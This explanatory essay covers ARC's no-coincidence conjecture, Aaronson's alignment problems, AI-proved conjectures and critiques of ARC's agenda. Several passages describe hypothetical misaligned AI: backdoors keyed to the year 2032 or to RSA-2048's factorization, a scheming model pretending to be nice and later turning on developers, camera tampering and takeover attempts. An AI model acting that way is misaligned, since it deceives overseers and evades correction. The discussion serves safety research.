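The Alignment Research Center told complexity theorists they should find the conjecture compelling and deep, both as a new weakening of NP = coNP and as a step towards formalizing heuristic arguments. It had already settled the simpler cases it tried, such as triangle counting, and did not suggest another easier problem to start with.

Neyman, who wrote the post, did his doctorate in Columbia University's theory group and had discussed the conjecture with a few professors of theoretical computer science. He called it "spicy" because many theorists think it is false. He did not say how many he had asked or how long they had thought about it, so his remark is only rough evidence of what theorists think.

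### Aaronson's group in Austin

Aaronson has taken the most sustained interest. He has spent most of his career on quantum computing, but began working on alignment during a two-year leave at OpenAI that started in 2022. A three-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) now supports his group at the University of Texas at Austin, which looks for ways to apply theoretical computer science to alignment.

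On 29 October 2025, Aaronson spoke remotely to an alignment workshop held by the UK AI Security Institute. He said recent progress in alignment was almost entirely empirical, and worried that methods with no theory behind them would stop working against a superintelligence. After a few years in the field, he still had no systematic account of what theorists could do about this, so he presented a collection of separate problems and asked the audience for more. He wanted his group to be "a theory consulting shop for the AI alignment community", and he was recruiting doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows.

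ARC's conjecture was one of about six problems in the talk. The others included:

- Watermarks: can a developer mark an AI system's outputs so that the mark survives translation and paraphrase?
- Backdoors: can someone hide a shutdown command in a network so well that the network cannot find it, and would not want to pay the cost of removing it?
- Generalization: why do networks often behave well on inputs unlike their training data?
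- Debate: can a weak but trustworthy judge force a powerful, untrustworthy AI system to tell the truth?

Aaronson presented the conjecture as the problem of distinguishing neural networks with random weights from those for which no input makes all the outputs negative. He told the workshop that he was sceptical of the conjecture but liked that the question has an answer.

The group's published contribution is its paper with Dunbar, then an undergraduate at the university. Aaronson said the paper makes it possible to ask the question properly for random networks but does not answer it.

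### Can a short digest replace the record of a training run?

Aaronson also passed on a newer question from Neyman, about how to explain a trained network. The training data and the random choices made during training may reveal structure that is hard to find in the network's weights alone. But this record can be far larger than the network, so Neyman asked whether a short digest of it would be just as useful.

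The answer matters for ARC's plan to turn the structure it finds during training into advice, because that advice can be at most a constant factor longer than the weights.

Aaronson stated the question without reference to AI. Let f be a function that turns m bits into n bits in polynomial time. For example, m might be n². In the AI case, the input x represents the training data and random choices, and f(x) represents the trained network. Some properties depend only on f(x), but we may be able to compute them efficiently only if we also know x. Is there an efficiently computable digest g(x), with a length proportional to n, from which we can compute the same properties efficiently? If n is 1,000 and m is n², x has a million bits, and the digest may have a few thousand.

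Aaronson suggested a possible counterexample based on the RSA encryption system:

1. Let N be the product of two secret primes p and q, each n bits long, and let f(x) = bˣ mod N, the remainder when N divides bˣ. Repeated squaring computes this quickly even when x has n² bits.
2. The properties of interest are the values of cˣ mod N for other numbers c that share no factor with N. Someone who knows x can compute them in the same way.
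3. The powers of c repeat after φ(N) = (p − 1)(q − 1) steps, if not sooner. So cˣ mod N depends only on the remainder r when φ(N) divides x. This remainder has at most about 2n bits, and it would be an ideal digest.
4. To find r we need φ(N). But anyone who knows both N and φ(N) can work out p + q = N − φ(N) + 1, and from that the two primes. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

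For example, if p = 5 and q = 11, then N = 55 and φ(N) = 40. With b = 2 and x = 123, the digest is the remainder of 123 on division by 40, which is 3, so f(x) is 2³ = 8. The same digest gives 3³ = 27 for c = 3. Anyone can find the digest when the primes are this small, but if they were a thousand bits long, someone who had all of x might still be unable to shorten it.

Aaronson called b a generator of the multiplicative group mod N, meaning that every number sharing no factor with N is a power of b mod N. No such b exists when N is the product of two different odd primes. The example still works if the powers of b take as long as possible to repeat mod N, because f(x) then determines cˣ mod N for every c, as the question requires. For N = 55, the longest possible period is 20, and 2 has this period.

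It is only a potential counterexample because another short digest might exist that does not require factoring N. It also fails against a quantum computer, which could factor N efficiently. The digest algorithm must also receive N without its factors, since otherwise it could use φ(N). If a training algorithm multiplied p and q itself, ARC's explaining algorithm would have access to both primes as it followed the training, and could easily produce the digest. The difficulty arises only if N comes from outside the training algorithm, for instance as part of the training data.

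In some cases a very short digest exists but is slow to use. Winer, writing for ARC in June 2026, gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce the network, but only by repeating the training. Winer suggests that the right advice might be a series of programs, starting with this short one, each longer but faster than the last. He sees a connection between watching a network's training and finding short descriptions of the network, but admits that ARC does not fully understand it.

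### Why outsiders now work on estimation

When ARC published the conjecture in February 2025, it had not worked on the problem directly for some time. It still considered the conjecture important, and said that its confidence in its whole research agenda depended partly on believing the conjecture. But since then, ARC has mostly invited outsiders to work on something else.

Aaronson ended the written version of his talk with a notice from Neyman about ten-week positions for visiting researchers at ARC, aimed especially at graduate students and postdocs in mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics. The notice describes the work on estimating average outputs but doesn't mention the conjecture. ARC's public contest with AIcrowd is also about estimation.

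Winer explains that this work suits outsiders because each can use the methods of their own field, and ARC still learns something from every new architecture. ARC can ask one academic to extend its estimates from simple networks to transformers, another to study Turing machines, and a third to look at a function from condensed matter physics.

The conjecture is harder to divide up in this way. An estimator that works for one kind of network counts as a result even if nobody can extend it. A verifier that recognizes nearly every kind of structure but misses one infinite family of circuits with P does not satisfy the conjecture. It could still be informative, but its inventor would have to convince others that the structures it recognizes are interesting.

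The part of ARC's agenda closest to the conjecture is finding structure and converting it into advice, not estimation. Winer describes this part as full of half-baked thoughts. He thinks that good toy examples on simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag". Reversible circuits are one such model, so even a partial result about them might supply an example.

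Other parts of the agenda are even harder to hand over. To predict how a network will behave in use, ARC must handle real-world inputs, whose distribution it knows only through examples. Winer says this problem now consists of well-defined technical questions, but that they currently require too much background to give to outsiders.

### AI provers as a new audience

ARC addressed its conjecture to human experts, but AI systems have since begun to settle famous problems in the same field. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of results from an internal model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the company consulted an independent advisory group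 at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish them. Gowers is a member of that group.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) listed about a dozen of the results that interested him most, and the no-coincidence conjecture is not among them. The list does include L = BPL, which means that algorithms with very little memory gain nothing essential from random choices. The corresponding question for polynomial time is whether P = BPP. A former visitor to ARC recalled Christiano describing the no-coincidence conjecture as somewhat like that question, though the resemblance is loose.

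A problem's absence from OpenAI's collection is only weak evidence that AI systems cannot solve it. Aaronson was surprised that the collection did not include a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture is that if a polynomial of degree d in many yes-or-no variables takes values between 0 and 1 and varies enough, then some single variable has a substantial influence on it. About a month later, Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that a startup called Physical Superintelligence had used an internal Claude model to prove the conjecture. The proof shows that some variable has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶.

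The results also affect how much weight to give the theorists who think ARC's conjecture is false. Expert opinion was right about L = BPL, and so was Aaronson's prediction. But many complexity theorists had doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved. That conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximate solution even slightly better than the one a standard method gives. Most experts were also wrong about the unitary synthesis problem, which asks whether every quantum operation can be carried out efficiently given access to a suitable yes-or-no function. They expected the answer to be no, but it is yes. These cases are a reason not to treat ARC's conjecture as settled by expert opinion, though they don't make it any more likely to be true.

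ARC thinks the conjecture is probably independent of the standard axioms. If so, an AI system couldn't prove it from those axioms. A system could still propose a particular V and test it on circuits that have P for many different reasons, but people would then have to decide whether the evidence was convincing without a Lean certificate.

A refutation would have to show that every possible V misses some circuit with property P. Complexity theorists often prove statements of this form by diagonalization, constructing an object that defeats each algorithm in turn. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with a diagonalization. Refuting ARC's conjecture would still be hard, because a refutation would also prove P ≠ NP if property P is as rare as ARC believes. After the VP ≠ VNP result, Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP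 at 96% and thought a proof might follow soon. A proof of P ≠ NP would leave ARC's conjecture open.

Even a computer-checked answer might not tell ARC what it wants to know. Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that the computer checks the wrong statement. ARC's formal conjecture also differs from the informal belief about explanations, so a correct proof might rest on a sampling trick that explains nothing.

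Someone has to understand the proof to find out which kind of answer it is. The proofs of the October results were difficult to understand. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI system. Gasarch reports that his colleague Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version and got one. For the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, four human experts had already written an exposition by the time Aaronson reported the proof.

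ARC's sampling conjecture is an example of what can happen to a question that few people work on. Hilton and colleagues had spent about six months on the subject and were about to release a paper when OpenAI's model found a counterexample. They studied it until they were confident that it was a fundamental obstacle and not a loophole in their wording. The counterexample mostly ended their interest in that line of research, so they published a one-paragraph summary by GPT-6 Astra instead of writing a full account. The same model can readily reconstruct a counterexample from that summary.

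Other alignment researchers have begun to use AI systems for mathematics. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes a project by Resolution, an AI safety startup that wants to understand why trained networks generalize. The company needed a computer-checked proof of resolution of singularities, a theorem in geometry. One researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan, and the agents then wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000.

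Resolution's agents had mathematical literature to follow, but nobody has written down a candidate for ARC's verifier. An AI system working on the conjecture would first have to decide what kinds of structure a circuit can have.

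## What a proof or a refutation would mean for alignment

ARC wants to use explanations to change how developers train AI systems. The conjecture bears on only one part of this plan, which is whether good explanations exist.

### From an explanation to a training signal

Developers now train a network by running it on many inputs and adjusting its weights to improve a score based on its behavior. Two networks that behave alike on every training input get the same score, even if one would behave very differently on other inputs. Hilton's example in *Low probability estimation* is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

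Ordinary testing can also miss failures that are simply rare. If one input in a million causes a catastrophe, 10,000 test runs probably won't trigger one, but a billion uses would trigger about 1,000.

ARC hopes to train on a network's internal workings as well. Christiano in *Returning to ARC* and Winer, writing for ARC, describe roughly the same plan:

1. Explain why the network does well in training. An algorithm follows the training, records structure as it appears in the weights, and turns it into advice.
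2. Use the explanation to predict what the network will do in other situations. An estimator combines the advice with a description of the expected inputs and calculates the probability of a catastrophe. ARC also hopes for "mechanistic anomaly detection", which would flag an output that looks good for a different reason than usual.
3. Train the network to lower the estimated probability.

Christiano illustrates the plan with a chess program. ARC's method would estimate a lower chance of winning in games where the program isn't trying to win, because the explanation has to include whatever makes trying effective. The method's output would never explicitly state that the program had stopped trying. ARC could also estimate the probability that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong, and this probability should jump when an AI system starts trying to take over.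 The method fails if the system can also fool the investigators, and Christiano admits that ARC's answer to that problem is far from complete.

### Christiano's two bets

The plan depends on two uncertain assumptions, and Christiano considers one much more likely than the other. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, and the conjecture is a precise version of this claim for one property of one kind of circuit.

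He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. In favor of the idea, he points out that mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. Gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of weights during training, finds much more complex phenomena, so perhaps it can find their explanations too. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already called the search for explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

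Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, extend the method to networks trained on real-world data, and answer questions that sampling can't answer. He regards the work as a backup plan in case existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he thinks is 20–30% likely.

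These odds limit how much a proof of the conjecture could help. Suppose that "very likely" means 90%, and that ARC can't succeed unless good explanations exist. Becoming certain that they exist would raise ARC's chance of success from 10% to about 11%, while becoming certain that they don't would lower it to 0. A refutation could therefore matter much more than a proof, but only if it showed that good explanations don't exist.

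When one reader thought the plan sounded like a bet on P = NP, Christiano replied that it isn't really related. One reason is that an efficient algorithm for finding advice would not have to solve an NP-complete problem. In the circuit case, suppose such an algorithm could find advice that makes V accept whenever such advice exists. Together, the algorithm and V would accept every circuit with property P and reject 99% of random circuits, but they could still accept some circuits without the property.

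### If the conjecture is true and V recognizes structure

ARC would most like to find a V whose advice describes the real reason a circuit has P. Dunbar and Aaronson write that an accurate verifier would be evidence that rare behaviors create detectable structure, which makes interpretability feasible. Reversible circuits can carry out any computation, so the advice might need a language that can express many kinds of reasons. ARC could then try to adapt this language to neural networks.

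However, the conjecture only requires the advice to exist. In the triangle-counting problem, people can also find the advice, because fast algorithms compute the largest singular value and its vectors. For circuits, the advice might be more like the seed of an obfuscation procedure, which V can check quickly but nobody can recover from the finished circuit. A proof would support the bet that explanations exist, but it wouldn't make them easier to find. Watching a network's training might reveal advice that nobody could find afterwards, but the conjecture doesn't cover training.

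Even with the advice, V's acceptance could be very weak evidence. Suppose V accepts 1% of random circuits and one in a billion has P, which is far more than ARC expects. Out of 100 billion random circuits, V would accept about a billion, and only about 100 of those would have P. If a hit stands for a catastrophic output, acceptance means only that the system might be safe. If V rejected the system with every possible advice string, that would prove that a catastrophic input exists, but nobody could try all the strings.

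The 99% condition applies only to random circuits, so it does not limit V's errors on trained networks. V must still accept every circuit with P, including any produced by training. But ARC finds a trained network's low loss surprising, and low loss is an average over inputs, while P is a claim about every input.

One could try to get around this by combining a network and a program that detects catastrophic outputs into a single circuit D. ARC's translation turns D into a reversible circuit that has P exactly when no input causes a catastrophe. But V could recognize every circuit the translation produces by the many bits that pass through unchanged. It could then accept them all, whether or not the network is safe, and still satisfy the conjecture.

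Someone would also have to write the program that detects catastrophes. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align AI systems to. A reader of Christiano's post objected that whether an action is aligned depends on what people meant and on the circumstances, which nobody can read from a network's weights. Another asked what would ensure that ARC's method preserves the intended meaning of a property, even if people can specify it well. Christiano answered that ARC is currently working on phenomena with precise definitions. For properties without a good definition, he said he has some thoughts but "far from a complete story".

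### If it is true for an uninteresting reason

ARC's first version of the conjecture would have been true because V could run a circuit on seven inputs. If a cleverer trick of this kind works for P, we will learn nothing about whether networks have explanations. ARC would then look for a better formal statement, as it did after its first two attempts.

A less extreme possibility is that V uses real structure, but only crudely. For the circuits that come from ARC's translation, V can accept based on the unchanged bits. These bits are a real feature of the circuit, and they make P far more likely than it would be by chance. But they don't explain why D never outputs 1, which is what we would care about if D contained a neural network.

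A V that accepts any circuit with a short enough description would be harder to classify. Its advice might not explain why P holds. But according to Winer, ARC's best guess is that certain types of compression are also the right way to communicate a network's structure. ARC might therefore still learn something from such a V.

### If it is false

The Alignment Research Center says it would want to know if the conjecture is false. A refutation might cause it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable and "pivot to a new research direction", unless the refutation only exploited a mistake in the formal statement. Dunbar and Aaronson conclude that if inscrutable circuits can be common, we should expect to find them in our AI models.

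A refutation alone would not establish this conclusion, because the circuits that defeat V might be extremely rare, or training might not be able to produce them.

Some kinds of training cannot produce counterexamples on their own, because a verifier can repeat the training. A fairly short program and a random seed determine the whole of AlphaZero, for example, so the verifier can use the seed as advice and rerun the training, just as it can rerun an obfuscation procedure.

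Language models are different because the record of their training includes the data, which can be far larger than the network. Almost any network might result from training on the right data, in which case this verifier would accept too many random networks. A refutation would therefore leave open whether training language models produces inscrutable circuits.

Even when this verifier works, it doesn't give ARC what it wants, because repeating AlphaZero's training reproduces the network without revealing how often it will fail. A network can therefore have advice that satisfies the conjecture and still be a black box for safety purposes.

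A refutation would give ARC a good reason to change direction if it proved that ordinary search methods tend to find circuits without usable advice. A refutation that only constructs one strange circuit for each possible V would provide little evidence about trained networks.

ARC may also discover that its plan fails even if no one proves or refutes the conjecture. It can test its matching sampling principle on one architecture at a time, and Christiano thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

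### If nobody can decide it

If the conjecture is true but independent of the standard axioms, ARC could still use a V that seems to work. The lack of a proof would be a smaller problem for ARC's plan than for one that depends on formal guarantees, since heuristic estimators only produce best guesses.

The evidence for V would have to come from testing it on circuits that have P for many different reasons, including circuits that people designed to defeat it. Relying on that evidence means assuming that untested circuits resemble tested ones, an assumption ARC refuses to make about a network's behavior.

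Winer's treatment of real-world data suggests when the assumption might be acceptable. He is willing to learn about a network's inputs from samples because nothing has optimized those inputs to fool us, whereas gradient descent has heavily optimized the network to look good. By the same reasoning, tests of V could be fairly convincing as long as nobody trains networks to pass V, since such training may find networks that V wrongly accepts.

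### Would a lookup table count as an explanation?

A commenter also questioned how useful ARC's explanations would be, asking whether a compressed lookup table of the training data would count as an explanation of low loss. Neyman answered that an explanation would have to include the facts a network has learned.

For property P, the limit on the advice's length rules out a plain table of the relevant inputs. With n = 20, that table would have about a trillion rows, while the circuit has only 8,000 gates, and the gap grows with n. But the advice for a network may be as long as the network itself, so if the network stores a compressed table, the advice can contain that table too.

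The commenter suspected that such an explanation would be a dead end. Predicting text very well probably requires something like intelligence, but it also requires a vast amount of knowledge, which accounts for most of the low loss. An explanation of the loss would therefore consist mainly of facts, and it would not rule out dangerous interactions among the network's many rules of thumb.

Neyman said that ARC did not yet have answers to some of the follow-up questions. The commenter replied that the hard part of alignment was instead recognizing catastrophic outputs, convincing others that they are catastrophic, and anticipating inputs that no dataset would lead people to expect.

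### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its agenda. He then wrote three posts about the obstacles, with ARC's support. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended them to readers interested in the objections. Matolcsi gave the ambitious version of the plan roughly a 0% chance of working, while his former colleagues usually gave it 10–20%.

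In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) doubts the no-coincidence principle even within mathematics. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture that, for every multiple n of 4, there is an n × n table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their entries.

We can roughly estimate how many tables should meet the condition by assuming that every row agrees with the first row in half of its entries and treating all other pairs of rows as independent. For n = 100, the estimate is about 10^(−981). Such tables do exist, and an algebraic construction explains them. But when Matolcsi wrote, mathematicians had no construction that covered every n, and ARC had found no simple heuristic argument. ARC was therefore committed to believing that the Hadamard conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone had missed. Matolcsi called this an awkward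 foundation for an alignment agenda.

Matolcsi was more worried about what he calls empirical regularities. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the network explains those events. An explanation of the network therefore has to include this pattern as a brute fact. But if it can also include "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to" as a brute fact, it will miss a model that is only pretending. He did not know how to decide which regularities an explanation may treat as brute facts.

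Explaining too much is also a problem. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm that looks for the deepest explanation might use up its computing time rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything related to deception. An ARC researcher first hoped to set the issue aside, but later conceded that no realistic application to alignment could avoid empirical regularities.

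Christiano replied in 2026, after ARC had changed its approach. ARC now wants to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as a network playing chess against a known opponent. Only facts about the input data may remain unexplained, and ARC wants these to be as simple as possible. For example, a tiny part of a network can store the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". But the claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would adopt it as a basic fact about the data. The advice also no longer has to cover unimportant details, because the estimator can work those out with more computing time.

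This is a much clearer division than the one Matolcsi criticized, and it partly answers the worry about lookup tables. The advice may contain a table of facts about the data, but ARC must still explain what the network does with them. Christiano acknowledges that the change makes the agenda look a lot more ambitious. ARC can't test the change until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. In an earlier comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a critic had asked for a less ambitious and more collaborative agenda. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique so far of its work on heuristic explanations.

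### Unusual reasons and rare triggers

Matolcsi's other two posts assume that ARC has found its explanations and ask whether they would be useful.

Anomaly detection goes back to an example in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Cameras film a diamond in a vault, and we want to know whether the diamond is there or someone has tampered with the cameras. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines that a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI guarding the vault fights them off with nanobots of its own. If nothing like this happened in training, the diamond is safe for an unusual reason, and the detector may raise a false alarm.

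A broader definition of "the usual reason" would avoid the false alarm but might miss a betrayal. A scheming AI does whatever will help it gain power later, so it may turn on its developers for the same reason it behaved well in training.

ARC had proposed to detect tampering by checking whether a plan produces incoherent results when half-finished. If we remove half the steps from a plan to fake two camera feeds, one camera may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. Removing half the steps from an honest plan might let a thief in, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi points out that this test fails if the robber is also attacking the cameras, because half of an honest defense would then leave some of them showing false pictures. ARC had no solution. In June 2026, Winer wrote that he could not even begin to explain how anomaly detection would work, and that work on it was mostly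 on hold.

An estimate of a catastrophe's probability can depend heavily on whether the conditions that cause it are correlated. In *Low probability estimation*, which shares its title with Hilton's talk, Matolcsi supposes that a network misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. The probability of all three occurring together is 8 in a trillion if they are independent, but 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times higher, if they always occur together.

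The right answer depends on the people who write the prompts, so even a perfect account of the network might not be enough to determine it. ARC held that the estimator needs only as much information as the network has. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what this meant.

A scheming AI could also wait for a signal that almost never appears in any test distribution. Christiano's old example is the factorization of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. The AI could recognize the correct factors immediately, but a random 1,024-bit number has only about a 10^(−308) chance of being one of them. Even a perfect estimate of the danger would be too small to influence training. ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need a more sophisticated method.

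In this case the behavior has a simple explanation, which is that the network checks whether two numbers multiply to give RSA-2048. ARC could be right that explanations exist, and could even find this one, but still be unable to train the behavior away by lowering the estimated probability.
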